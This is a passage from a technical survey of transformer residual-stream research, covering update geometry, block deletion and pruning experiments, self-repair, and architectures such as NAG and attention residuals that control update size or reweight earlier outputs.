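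The training experiments give more direct evidence about whether attention needs to write parallel components. He, Zhang and Yan trained models with 296 million to 2.7 billion parameters from scratch, removing a parallel component from attention throughout. In one version they removed the component along the state, and in the other they removed the component along the token's own value vector. Both versions reached a lower validation loss than ordinary models at 296, 436 and 528 million parameters.

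They tested the two largest model sizes on six benchmarks. At 1.4 billion parameters, the average score rose from 58.5 to 58.8 percent when they removed the component along the state, and to 59.2 when they removed the one along the token's own value. At 2.7 billion, it rose from 60.2 to 60.9 and 61.7. But removing the component along the token's own value at 1.4 billion parameters lowered the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 65.1 to 62.8.

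The more successful version also removed the token's own contribution, the same edit that made finished models 8 to 10 points worse. A finished model relies on that contribution, but a model can be trained to work without it. The skip connection already carries the token's state forward, and the MLPs could still write along it. Attention in ordinary models may therefore contain parallel components that training could have avoided, even though removing them after training hurts performance.

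### The part a token's own state predicts

Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, splits updates differently, into a part that can be predicted from a token's own state and a remainder. For each state h, Yoo finds similar states at the same layer and fits a simple map T that predicts their next states. The predicted update is T(h) − h, and the remainder is the actual next state minus T(h). The study covers DistilGPT2, four Pythia models and two Mamba models, which process sequences without attention.

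The full update pointed in almost the same direction as the predicted update, but the rest of the update often made an angle of more than 60 degrees with it. Yoo concludes that most of an update is a routine transformation of each token, while the remainder carries much of the important computation.

To test this, Yoo replaced the true next state with T(h) and let the rest of the model run. Larger errors in T(h) tended to change the output more, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 in the Pythia models but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. This is weak evidence that the remainder is special, because larger errors of almost any kind should change the output more.

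The geometry is also partly a product of the fitting method. Least squares tends to leave errors that are unrelated to the predictions, because adjusting the predictions would reduce any error that was related to them. The fits may also not be very good. In one comparison, the linear maps had an average error of 0.41 relative to the next state. Copying the old state would give an error about equal to the relative update size, which Gahtan and colleagues put at 0.54 on average in Pythia-160M. A map with an error of 0.41 might therefore do only a little better than predicting no update.

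The split also does not separate attention from the MLPs. If similar states usually attend to similar context, a map fitted to single tokens can predict part of what attention writes. The near-perfect alignment Yoo reports is between two versions of the update, so the update itself could be at any angle to the state.

### How orthogonal are real updates?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from studies that compare different pairs of vectors.

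| Study | Models | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deja Vu* | OPT | Update and state | Near 0 |
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 | Update and state | Mostly negative, then positive from mid-depth in Llama 3.1 70B |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Update and state | Turns positive, mostly at 56–75% of depth |
| He, Zhang and Yan | Qwen3-0.6B | Attention update and state, ignoring sign | Average 0.25 |
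| Fernando and Guitchounts | Llama 3.1 8B | Consecutive states | Rises with depth |
| Patrawala and colleagues | Seven families | Updates of two blocks | About −0.2 for neighbours in five families |
| Gahtan and colleagues | Six models | Updates of neighbouring blocks, by CKA | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| Aubry and colleagues | Over 30 models | All updates together, by line-shape score | Straighter with training |
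| Gerstner and Schütze | Twelve models | Input and output weights of MLP neurons | Positive early, negative late |
| Yoo | Pythia, DistilGPT2, Mamba | Actual and predicted update | Near 1 |

Only the first four rows measure the angle between an update and the state it joins. They support near-orthogonality as a rough description of many updates, including those in OPT, but not as a general law. In Llama and Qwen models, the average cosine changes sign with depth, so it must pass through zero at some point. An average over all layers could therefore be close to zero even if few individual layers were. Averaging over tokens can also hide large cosines of opposite sign, so the absolute value in Qwen3-0.6B is useful.

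The description fails for some updates. When a late block cancels the massive activations at the first token, as in Llama 3.1 8B, its update can point in nearly the opposite direction to the state.

Whether a cosine of 0.25 counts as nearly orthogonal depends on whether one wants to predict the state's direction or its length. If an update is 0.3 times as long as the state, a cosine of 0.25 turns the state almost as far as an orthogonal update would (15.1 degrees against 16.7), but lengthens it by 11.4 percent instead of 4.4 percent. Over 36 blocks, that would make the state about 48 times as long instead of about 5 times.

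## What happens when a block is removed or the stream is disturbed?

Deleting one of the middle blocks of a trained transformer changes only a minority of its top predictions, but deleting the first block ruins its performance. Losing a single layer can also break a model's ability to do arithmetic.

The additive form partly explains this tolerance, because removing a block subtracts one fairly small vector from a long sum. But a network would be just as tolerant if its blocks duplicated one another, compensated for one another, or made independent contributions to the sum. Tolerance is therefore weak evidence that blocks refine a running prediction.

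### How an error passes through later blocks

Deleting block k passes hₖ₋₁ to the next block instead of hₖ, which introduces an error of −Δₖ. If this error did not change the updates of later blocks, it would reach the end unchanged while the state grew. In the earlier example, where the token norm grew 4.9-fold over 36 blocks, deleting the first update (r = 0.30) would leave an error 6 percent as long as the final state.

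Later blocks do react, however. Let Jₗ be the Jacobian of block l, the matrix of derivatives of its update with respect to the state it receives. Block l turns a small error e into (I + Jₗ)e, where the identity matrix I comes from the skip connection. By the end, the error is approximately

(I + Jₙ)(I + Jₙ₋₁) … (I + Jₖ₊₁)(−Δₖ)

Each factor can lengthen or shorten the error. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) derive the error's new length in *Chaos in reason*. The formula is the earlier one for adding an update to a state, with the error e in place of the state and the block's reaction Jₗe in place of the update. If the reaction is 0.3 times as long as the error and orthogonal to it, the error grows by 4.4 percent, about as fast as the state in the example. At that length, the reaction shrinks the error only if the cosine between the two is below −0.15. A reaction of −e cancels the error. A reaction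 of 0.5e makes it 1.5 times as long, and ten such blocks in a row would multiply it by about 58. Patrawala and colleagues found reactions close to −e and close to 0.5e in the same blocks, along different directions.

In the toy model, deleting block 1 creates an error of length 1. Block 2 lengthens the error to 1.33 because its update depended on what block 1 wrote.

Normalisation weakens these reactions. Jaca and colleagues show that RMSNorm removes the part of a small error that lies along the state and divides the rest by a number proportional to the state's length. Because the state is longer in late blocks, a late block reacts less than an early one to an error of the same length, unless larger weights or gains compensate. The skip connection still carries the whole error forward.

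Jaca and colleagues also slightly displaced one token's embedding in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning. The disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last ones. Its size in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, so the linear approximation works well for disturbances this small, though deleting a block is a much larger disturbance.

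Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobian of every block in three trained models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and multiplied each model's Jacobians together. Although Llama's stream has 4,096 dimensions, the product had an effective rank of 6.7, so a small random change at the start affects the final state almost entirely along about seven directions. Training produces most of this narrowing. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank was about 326 before training and 42 after.

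Even if the product has low rank, it may greatly amplify errors in the few directions that remain. A matrix can also amplify errors when all its eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9) has two eigenvalues of 0.9, yet it turns (0, 1) into (5, 0.9), which is about five times as long. Applying the matrix many times would eventually shrink any vector, but a transformer applies each block only once. Fernando and Guitchounts found that early blocks are strongly "non-normal", which makes such temporary growth possible. They ran each token's state through the block without any other tokens, so their Jacobians leave out how attention depends on the context.

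An error that enters early also passes through more factors. *Later Is Better* (2026) measured this in a 12-layer vision transformer by reducing the number of image tokens at different depths. The network amplified the resulting distortion much more when it entered in the first four layers than in the last four. The paper explains this with an upper bound, the product of the later factors' norms, though actual errors can stay well below it. If a change in the input made every factor's norm 5 percent larger, the bound would rise by 71 percent for an error entering at layer 1, but only 5 percent for one entering at layer 11.

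### Deleting and swapping blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted blocks from a trained 54-block residual network that classifies images. Deleting a single block made a noticeable difference only if it was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting ten blocks from the residual network raised its error to about 20 percent, roughly three times the intact network's error. Shuffling more and more blocks also raised the error smoothly.

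A proposed explanation is based on counting paths. The signal can pass through each block or skip it, so n blocks provide 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. Deleting several blocks removes a larger share of long paths than of short ones. With ten of 54 blocks deleted, 34 percent of the paths that pass through five blocks remain, compared with 8 percent of those through eleven and 0.04 percent of those through 27. If the network relies mainly on short paths, it should behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are averaged, and lose accuracy gradually as paths are removed.

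However, the paths are separate terms of a sum only if the blocks are linear. For a nonlinear block, f(h + u) is not f(h) + f(u), so the output does not split into 2ⁿ contributions. The count is exact for gradients, because multiplying out the factors (I + J) gives one term per path. Veit and colleagues found that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which are only 0.45 percent of all paths. They then trained a network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, and its error was 5.96 percent, compared with 6.10 percent for ordinary training. This is good evidence that training doesn't need the long paths, but it doesn't show that the short ones work independently.

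Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tried similar interventions on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They deleted each layer in turn, or swapped it with its neighbour, and compared the predictions on a million tokens with those of the intact model. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their top predictions unless the intervention affected layers near either end. Deleting or swapping the first layer made every model's predictions extremely uncertain. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in some models, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions.

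Removing the first layer does damage, as expected from the length of its update. In GPT-2, that update is much longer than the embedding, so deleting the layer removes nearly the whole state that later blocks normally receive. Lad and colleagues similarly describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding.

They also found that swapping two middle layers does less harm than deleting one. The additive form explains this too. Suppose that two adjacent blocks would write u₁ and u₂ if both received the state h, and that their Jacobians are J₁ and J₂. To a first approximation, the two orders give

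normal order: h + u₁ + u₂ + J₂u₁

swapped: h + u₁ + u₂ + J₁u₂

Swapping two blocks keeps both updates and changes only how the blocks affect each other, whereas deleting the first block removes both u₁ and the second block's response to it. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) likewise report in *Transformer Layers as Painters* that language models can handle some kinds of problem when middle layers are skipped, reordered or run in parallel.

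An altered model that keeps 95 percent of the original's top predictions can still change many tokens in a long answer. If changes at different tokens were independent, the two models would agree on all of 100 consecutive tokens only 0.6 percent of the time. Many of the changes may be harmless synonyms, but others, such as a wrong digit in a calculation, would be errors.

### Pruning by similarity

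If deleting one block does little harm, deleting many might make a model smaller without much damage. Men and colleagues removed layers one at a time and found that perplexity tended to rise more when the removed layer had higher Block Influence, meaning a lower cosine similarity between the states entering and leaving it.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) instead measured the angle between states n layers apart, as a fraction of 180 degrees, and deleted the run of n layers with the smallest angle. Such runs usually lie deep in the model, where updates are often small relative to the state. For example, ten mutually orthogonal updates, each a tenth as long as the current state, turn it by only 18 degrees in total. Gromov and colleagues then "healed" the model by briefly training it on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

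After healing, accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, stayed almost flat until the researchers had removed 45 to 55 percent of the layers in Llama 2 models, then fell abruptly to chance. The same drop came at about 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in Qwen models. Next-token loss, however, rose steadily with the number of layers removed. MMLU accuracy changes only when the model ranks a different answer letter first, so a model can be considerably damaged without a change in its accuracy.

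Healing, a little training after layers are removed, makes the results harder to interpret. Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers except the last. Without healing, this quickly ruined the model, but with healing it worked almost as well as choosing layers by similarity. The experiment therefore shows mainly that a smaller network can recover with a little training. It doesn't show that the original network made no use of those layers.

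In Llama 2 70B, any amount of pruning lowered scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. To check whether long answers caused the drop in mathematics scores, Gromov and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU, and found that those scores held up under pruning. They concluded that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because the intact model scored only about 43 percent on MMLU with written reasoning, compared with 69 percent without it.

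*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing one layer at certain depths severely lowered scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test, while most single removals left summarisation fairly intact. Accuracy on elementary arithmetic fell even when the model didn't have to generate any text, so errors that build up during generation cannot fully explain the lower scores.

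Small errors can also disrupt the answers of models that reason at length. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) describes models that still found the right candidate solution after losing one or two layers, but then kept rechecking cases they had already ruled out. Some sensitive layers are early ones. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B depended on more of its layers for MathQA, a set of maths problems, than for HellaSwag, and that removing an early layer lowered MathQA accuracy by up to 6 percentage points.

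### What later computations depend on

Csordás and colleagues tested whether later layers use what a skipped layer would have written, which output scores don't measure. They skipped each layer of Llama 3.1 70B in turn and measured how much every later layer's update changed, relative to its normal length. They recorded the largest change across all tokens and prompts so that rare uses of a layer would show up.

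Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed the updates of later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though it affected the output about as much. The contributions of late layers to the prediction therefore seem important but largely independent of one another.

In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Most layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect. Some decline with depth is inevitable, because a layer can influence later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, and the last layer has none. But a layer halfway up an 80-layer model still has about 40 attention sublayers above it, so the architecture cannot explain why the influence disappears so early. They interpret this to mean that late layers adjust the prediction for the current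 token and do not compute results for later tokens to use.

If models solve problems by combining intermediate results across layers, they should use deep layers more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how much skipping each layer affected later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition problems in the MATH dataset, or with the number of facts a model had to link to answer questions in the MQuAKE dataset. They used 20 examples for each level.

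They also erased the information at one token after a given layer by replacing its state with an average one. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, every token mattered until about the middle of the model, and numbers needed for later steps did not stay important for more layers than the other tokens.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model uses extra layers for extra steps, but they don't rule it out. A written solution breaks a hard problem into small steps, so each token may need no more depth than a token in an easy solution. The architecture also allows models to use depth this way, since small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on synthetic maths problems did use more layers for later steps.

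Alex Turner proposed another test of how far back a layer depends on earlier layers. Each sublayer receives only the sum of what the previous k layers wrote, and the "effective layer horizon" is the smallest k at which the model still works about as well as before. Turner expected older updates to matter less because they make up a smaller share of the stream as it grows.

Joseph Miller limited each layer of GPT-2 XL to reading what the previous k layers had written, where k is the horizon. The loss was almost 9 at the shortest horizon and fell smoothly towards its normal value of 3.14 as the horizon grew, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. This suggests that layers rely on information written more than ten layers earlier. But longer horizons also restrict fewer layers, because the limit doesn't affect a layer with fewer than k layers before it. At a horizon of 25, about half of the model's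 48 layers are unaffected.

A very short horizon would be evidence against Veit and colleagues' view, because a path that skips most blocks could then contribute little. The smooth curve does not establish whether their view is right. It also doesn't test refinement, because removing the older updates would remove most of any running estimate.

### Moving between two states

Deletion disturbs the stream by a fixed amount. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, varied the amount gradually. They took two prompts, recorded the state at the last token after the first layer, and called these states A and B. They then ran the first prompt again with that state replaced by

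A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final state moved. If the later layers were linear, the distance would rise in a straight line. For two prompts with different continuations, the final state instead barely moved at first, jumped somewhere in between, and then barely moved again.

Janiak and colleagues infer that the stream contains "stable regions", and that later layers suppress differences within a region and amplify them at the boundaries between regions. They measured the state before the unembedding and the final softmax, so the flat stretches aren't a side effect of probabilities close to 0 or 1. The jump at a boundary was still clear, though less sharp, when they altered the state after layer 7.

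The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models had sharper jumps. The lines were almost straight in untrained models and bent into steps as training went on, so the regions come from training rather than from the skip connections alone. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

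Pairs of prompts with similar meanings gave nearly straight lines in the smallest Qwen2 model, which Janiak and colleagues take as a sign that both states lie in the same region. This evidence is less convincing because they divided each distance by its value at α = 1, and any smooth function looks straight over a short enough range.

A model can tolerate a lost update within a stable region because later layers remove part of the error, but near a boundary the same error could change the answer. An average over many tokens doesn't show this difference. The regions describe states between two ordinary prompts, so they don't show how smoothly a model behaves on unfamiliar text.

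### Self-repair

Later components sometimes compensate for a missing one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model that was completing factual statements. They replaced an attention sublayer's output with its output on another prompt and measured how much each later sublayer contributed to the logit of the original top token. In one example, after they did this at layer 18, the attention sublayer at layer 20 contributed more, and several late MLPs that had been lowering the token's logit lowered it less.

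In the toy model, the total effect of removing block 1 was larger than the direct effect. Self-repair makes the total effect smaller than the direct effect, and McGrath and colleagues found this for most layers and prompts. Their model was trained without any parts being randomly switched off, so it did not learn this compensation as a defence against missing components.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair across ordinary text by replacing single attention heads in several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Replacing a head sometimes raised the logit.

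Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Let S and S′ be the numbers it divides by before and after the replacement, and let D be the change in the head's direct effect. If no other component reacts, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · D

A head that helps predict a token often writes partly in the direction of the state, so replacing its output tends to shorten the state, and normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the logit is 15, the state becomes about 2 percent shorter (S/S′ = 1.02), and D is −0.5. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalisation offsets almost 0.3 of the drop. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the number as only a rough guide.

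This overstates how much the prediction recovers, because probabilities depend on differences between logits and normalisation enlarges rival logits too. If the nearest rival has a logit of 13 and the head does not affect it, the correct token's lead falls from 2 to 1.53. Normalisation adds about 0.3 back to the correct token's logit but only 0.03 to its lead.

Another part of the repair comes from what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. If the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. For one head in Llama 7B, a single neuron repaired at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. The neurons differ between prompts, so models do not seem to have a fixed set of repair neurons.

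### Does tolerance show refinement?

Suppose ten blocks each add 0.3 to the correct token's lead over its nearest rival. Deleting one lowers the lead from 3 to 2.7, so the top prediction stays the same. These blocks could be refining an estimate or contributing independently, like members of an ensemble. The network would also tolerate losing either of two blocks that write the same information, if one copy is enough. Veit and colleagues used ensembles to explain deletion experiments on image networks, and Greff and colleagues used refinement to explain the same kind of experiment.

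The accounts differ more in their predictions about later updates. If blocks contribute independently, later updates should stay the same after a deletion. If blocks refine an estimate, later ones should compensate for part of the damage, because they start from a worse estimate. If there is a backup component, it should become more active while most others stay as they were, and deleting it as well should do far more damage than either deletion alone.

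By this standard, the second half of Llama 3.1 70B looks more like a set of independent contributions, because skipping a late layer barely changes later updates. McGrath and colleagues' results look more like backup, since only one later attention sublayer increased its contribution. Both could be true of the same model. An update with a cosine of only 0.05 with the correct token's unembedding direction can double its direct effect by changing by 5 percent of its length in that direction, which would barely affect Csordás and colleagues' measure.

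Rushing and Nanda offer some evidence for refinement. They fed one attention head's output back into its own input and found that its direct effect fell, as if the head contributes less once the state already contains its result. For other heads, the direct effect rose. They also had the impression that the rest of the model does not compensate when induction heads, or heads that copy information from the previous token, are removed. These heads fit the circuit view better than the refinement view.

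Repeating layers gives a little more support to the view that blocks refine the prediction. When Lad and colleagues ran groups of layers from the second half of a model twice, its predictions became more confident. Repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent of the model's depth also improved its scores on standard tests. If the layers acted only as an ensemble, counting some of them twice could also raise confidence, but it probably would not make the answers more accurate.

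It is hard to infer refinement from a model's tolerance of block removal, because the two are clearest at different depths. Middle layers are the easiest to delete, yet the logit lens shows little progress there towards the final prediction. Late layers show the clearest signs of refinement, but the last of them are among the hardest to remove. Middle layers may still be refining features that the unembedding cannot decode, but an unchanged output after deletion is not evidence of this.

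## Are small late updates useful refinement or wasted depth?

Small late updates in ordinary transformers are probably useful, but these models could use their depth better. Several architectures control the size of late updates or let each block weight earlier outputs differently, and most reach a lower loss than pre-norm models of the same size. The best-documented gain is equivalent to training with about 25 percent more compute, which is probably smaller than it would be if most late blocks did nothing.

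### Two explanations for a small update

Newton's method finds √2 by repeatedly correcting a guess. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216. The corrections shrink because each one leaves less error to remove, but the last one is still needed to get six accurate digits. Late blocks may make small updates for the same reason.

The other explanation is dilution, in which each block's share of the residual stream shrinks as the stream's vector gets longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that a layer can overwrite the state only if its output is about as long as the state. After 64 independent updates of equal length, that output would have to be eight times as long as each update. Figliolia and Millidge accept that refinement may explain some of the shrinkage, but argue that the architecture also causes it. That would waste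 capacity, since a late block takes as much compute to run as an early one.

Blocks can write longer vectors as the stream grows, so the additive form alone does not imply dilution. Over much of GPT-2 XL's depth, the updates grow roughly in proportion to the state, and the early updates are the ones whose share of the state shrinks. A remedy for dilution might therefore work by strengthening late blocks or by making early outputs easier to retrieve.

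If late updates are small because little error remains, they should stay small even in a model that can easily make updates of any relative size. If they are small because the stream's growth suppresses them, they should get larger in such a model, and the loss should fall.

A third possibility is that similar layers reduce error by averaging. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) suggests this explanation for its finding that depth's contribution to the loss is inversely proportional to the number of layers. If n layers make independent errors of the same typical size, averaging them divides the squared error by n. Every layer then helps, but added layers act as more members of an ensemble rather than as further steps of reasoning.

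### LayerNorm Scaling

In 2025, Wenfang Sun and colleagues named the weak contribution of late pre-norm layers the "curse of depth". The argument is based on how weakly late blocks respond to small changes in a state with a large norm. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) argues that this weak response limits what very deep layers can compute. But a block that responds weakly to small changes can still write very different vectors for states that point in very different directions.

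The same paper describes models that differed only in their number of layers, from 12 to 32. Layers in the deeper models were less useful and more redundant. Averaging would also produce this pattern, since each member of a larger ensemble matters less.

Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, shrinks the normalised input of layer l:

input = LayerNorm(h)/√l

According to *IMU-1* (2026), which applies the method to a small language model, the scaling lets deeper layers have a proportional effect on the output. With fixed weights, however, it makes their updates smaller relative to the state. Suppose that the starting state and every unscaled update have length 1, that all are orthogonal, and that each layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input. Without scaling, the state entering layer 32 has length 5.7, and the update is 18 percent as long. With scaling, the state has length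 2.2 and the update has length 0.18, or 8 percent of the state's length.

Training can offset the factor by enlarging weights or gains, so this arithmetic is not enough to predict what a trained model does, but the measurements are consistent with it. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that LayerNorm Scaling did not improve the use of depth on any of three diagnostics and concentrated computation in earlier layers. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training generally used their depth more, with or without the scaling.

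Srivastava and Kanan trained models with up to 512 layers and tuned the learning rate for every method at every depth. LayerNorm Scaling made models worse beyond 96 layers. Ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512. Srivastava and Kanan's own design had the lowest loss at every depth, even though it lets the stream grow more than pre-norm does.

### Controlling the direction and size of updates

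Oh, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Residual Connections*, removed the parallel component of each update, which only rescales the state:

new state = h + Δ − sh, where s = (Δ · h)/‖h‖²

In the toy model, block 2 wrote (−0.39, 0, 0, 0.78) to the state (3, 4, 1, 0). This rule would change the update to (−0.26, 0.18, 0.05, 0.78), so the second and third entries would no longer be zero.

Oh and colleagues tested the rule on image classifiers. On ImageNet-1k, a standard set of about 1.3 million images, it raised the accuracy of a 12-block vision transformer from 71.1 to 75.5 percent. On two smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it changed convolutional ResNets' accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction. At a width of 768, the rule's extra arithmetic is about 0.05 percent of what an MLP sublayer needs.

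Dilution does not explain these results well. The largest gains came in vision transformers with 6 or 12 blocks, where dilution should be mild, rather than in ResNets with up to 101 layers. The rule also does not stop the stream from growing, since every orthogonal update lengthens it. In the ordinary 6-block transformer, the update-to-state cosine fell during training and often became negative, so the parallel component sometimes shortened the state. The language models described earlier, which were trained without parallel components in attention, improved by less than two points.

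Figliolia and Millidge also control the size of the update. Their norm-agnostic network, NAG, stores the direction of the state separately from its length. Each sublayer receives only the direction u. The network centres the sublayer's output on zero, removes the component along u and rescales the remainder to the same length as u. If v is the result, the next direction is

(u + gv)/√(1 + g²)

The step size g is the layer's learned maximum times a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well u matches 32 learned directions. The relative update size is exactly g, so the angle by which the sublayer turns the state does not depend on the state's length. The stored length grows by a factor of √(1 + g²), and its final value determines how sharply the output probabilities concentrate on the top tokens.

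In ordinary pre-norm models, states that point in nearly the same direction can differ in length. Figliolia and Millidge grouped states by direction and found that the 10th percentile of length was 19 to 28 percent below the group's average, while the 90th percentile was 21 to 30 percent above it. If a pre-norm sublayer adds an update that is orthogonal to the state and 0.3 times as long as an average state, it turns a state 28 percent shorter than average by about 23 degrees, but a state 30 percent longer than average by only about 13 degrees.

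After 50 billion training tokens, NAG had a lower training loss than ordinary models at every depth tested, from 18 to 40 layers, and its advantage generally grew with depth. At 22 layers, the loss was 2.337 with NAG and 2.355 without it. The deeper models were made narrower to keep the size constant, and all were mixture-of-experts models that use 150 million of their 900 million parameters for each token. NAG raised accuracy on HellaSwag by 0.9 points at 18 layers and 1.9 at 40, but results on other benchmarks were mixed. It adds few parameters and little computation.

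The learned step sizes are evidence against the comparison with Newton's method. Figliolia and Millidge initialised the maximum step at 1/√l, so late layers began with smaller steps than early ones. After training, the average step was about the same at every depth, although the model could have learned to keep late steps small.

However, equal turns do not mean that every layer is equally necessary. When Figliolia and Millidge trained NAG to skip 40 percent of its sublayer computations, the loss rose by only 0.039. NAG also changes the output layer and adds gates, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of step size. Srivastava and Kanan improved their models while letting the norm grow, whereas NAG cut it by a factor of about 120 in one comparison. Controlling update size may matter more than the norm itself.

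### Attention residuals

The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced the fixed sum with a learned weighted average. Let v₀ be the embedding and vᵢ the output of sublayer i. The input to sublayer l is

xₗ = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

αᵢ = exp(wₗ · RMSNorm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(wₗ · RMSNorm(vⱼ))

where i and j run over the embedding and all earlier outputs, and wₗ is a vector that the sublayer learns. Every wₗ starts at zero, which gives all sources equal weight. Because the sublayer then normalises xₗ, an equal-weight average has the same effect as the plain sum. The model therefore begins as an ordinary pre-norm transformer and learns to depart from it.

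In the toy model, v₀ is (3, 4, 0, 0) and v₁ is (0, 0, 1, 0). If block 2 had w = (0, 0, 0.69, 0), the scores would be 0 and 1.39, and the weights would be 0.2 and 0.8. Block 2's input after normalisation would be (0.94, 1.25, 1.25, 0), so the third entry, which its neuron uses, would be 1.25 instead of 0.39. Block 2 can therefore amplify what block 1 wrote without block 1 writing a longer vector.

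The full version must keep every earlier output. Weighting group totals instead uses less memory and preserves most of the benefit with about eight groups.

The Kimi Team compared the full and grouped versions with pre-norm at five sizes, from 194 to 528 million active parameters, training on 39 to 119 billion tokens. At the largest size, the loss was 1.719 with pre-norm, 1.692 with the full version and 1.693 with the grouped version. From curves fitted to all five sizes, they estimate that a pre-norm model would need 1.25 times as much compute to match the grouped version.

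They then trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It matched or beat an ordinary version on all 15 benchmarks. MMLU rose from 73.5 to 74.6 percent, the MATH score from 53.5 to 57.1, and GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, from 36.9 to 44.4. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so that gain is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The method added less than 4 percent to training time when the team split the model's layers across devices, and less than 2 percent to typical inference time.

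Smaller experiments suggest that most of the gain requires access to distant outputs. In a 16-block model, attention residuals lowered the loss from 1.766 with pre-norm to 1.737. When each sublayer could use only the embedding and the last eight outputs, the loss was 1.764, almost no better than pre-norm. That restriction keeps old outputs from piling up, so it should have helped more if dilution of late updates were the main problem. Learned weights that did not depend on the input achieved more than half of the full gain, with a loss of 1.749.

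Attention residuals also changed which model shape works best. The Kimi Team trained 25 shapes with the same compute and number of active parameters. The best ordinary model had a width about 60 times its number of blocks, while the best model with attention residuals had a ratio of about 45 and was therefore deeper. This is better evidence that the method improves the use of depth than a lower loss alone.

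Kimi has since used the method in K3, its July 2026 model. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, puts the overhead at about 4 percent in training and 2 percent in inference, and describes the improvement as small but consistent. K3's scores don't isolate the method's effect, because other parts of the model changed too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a second large model that uses the grouped version, with four transformer blocks in each group.

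### Delta attention residuals and hyper-connections

Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, keep the ordinary stream and add a weighted average of earlier updates to each sublayer's input:

xₗ = h + Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

The stream already contains each update once, so the update's weight in a sublayer's input becomes 1 + αᵢ. The sublayer can at most double an earlier update and cannot remove it. In a 7.6-billion-parameter model, a version that groups the updates lowered perplexity from 17.4 to 16.0, but training ran 35 percent slower. Training also lasted only about 1.3 billion tokens, so the gain might shrink in a longer run.

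Luo and colleagues also report that attention residuals made this model worse than pre-norm. This is not evidence against the Kimi Team's method, because Luo and colleagues averaged cumulative states, which are all much alike, whereas the Kimi Team averages separate outputs or group totals.

A later variant, *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, gives different parts of the vector their own weights. Even with optimised code, training ran at 55 to 88 percent of ordinary speed, so the low overhead that the Kimi Team reports depends on both the design and a good deal of engineering.

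DeepSeek-V4's parallel streams are an example of manifold-constrained hyper-connections. If the columns of X are the streams at one position, a sublayer receives Xq and changes them to

XR + Δpᵀ

The vector q controls how the sublayer combines the streams into its input, p controls how much of its output goes to each stream, and R is the mixing matrix described earlier. All three depend on the current state. The Kimi Team estimates that this design, with four streams, moves about six times as much data to and from memory as grouped attention residuals do.

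Two other papers, *Multi-Gate Residuals* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Depth Memory*, compared these methods with pre-norm while testing designs of their own. The table gives validation losses, which are comparable only within a row because the data differ between rows.

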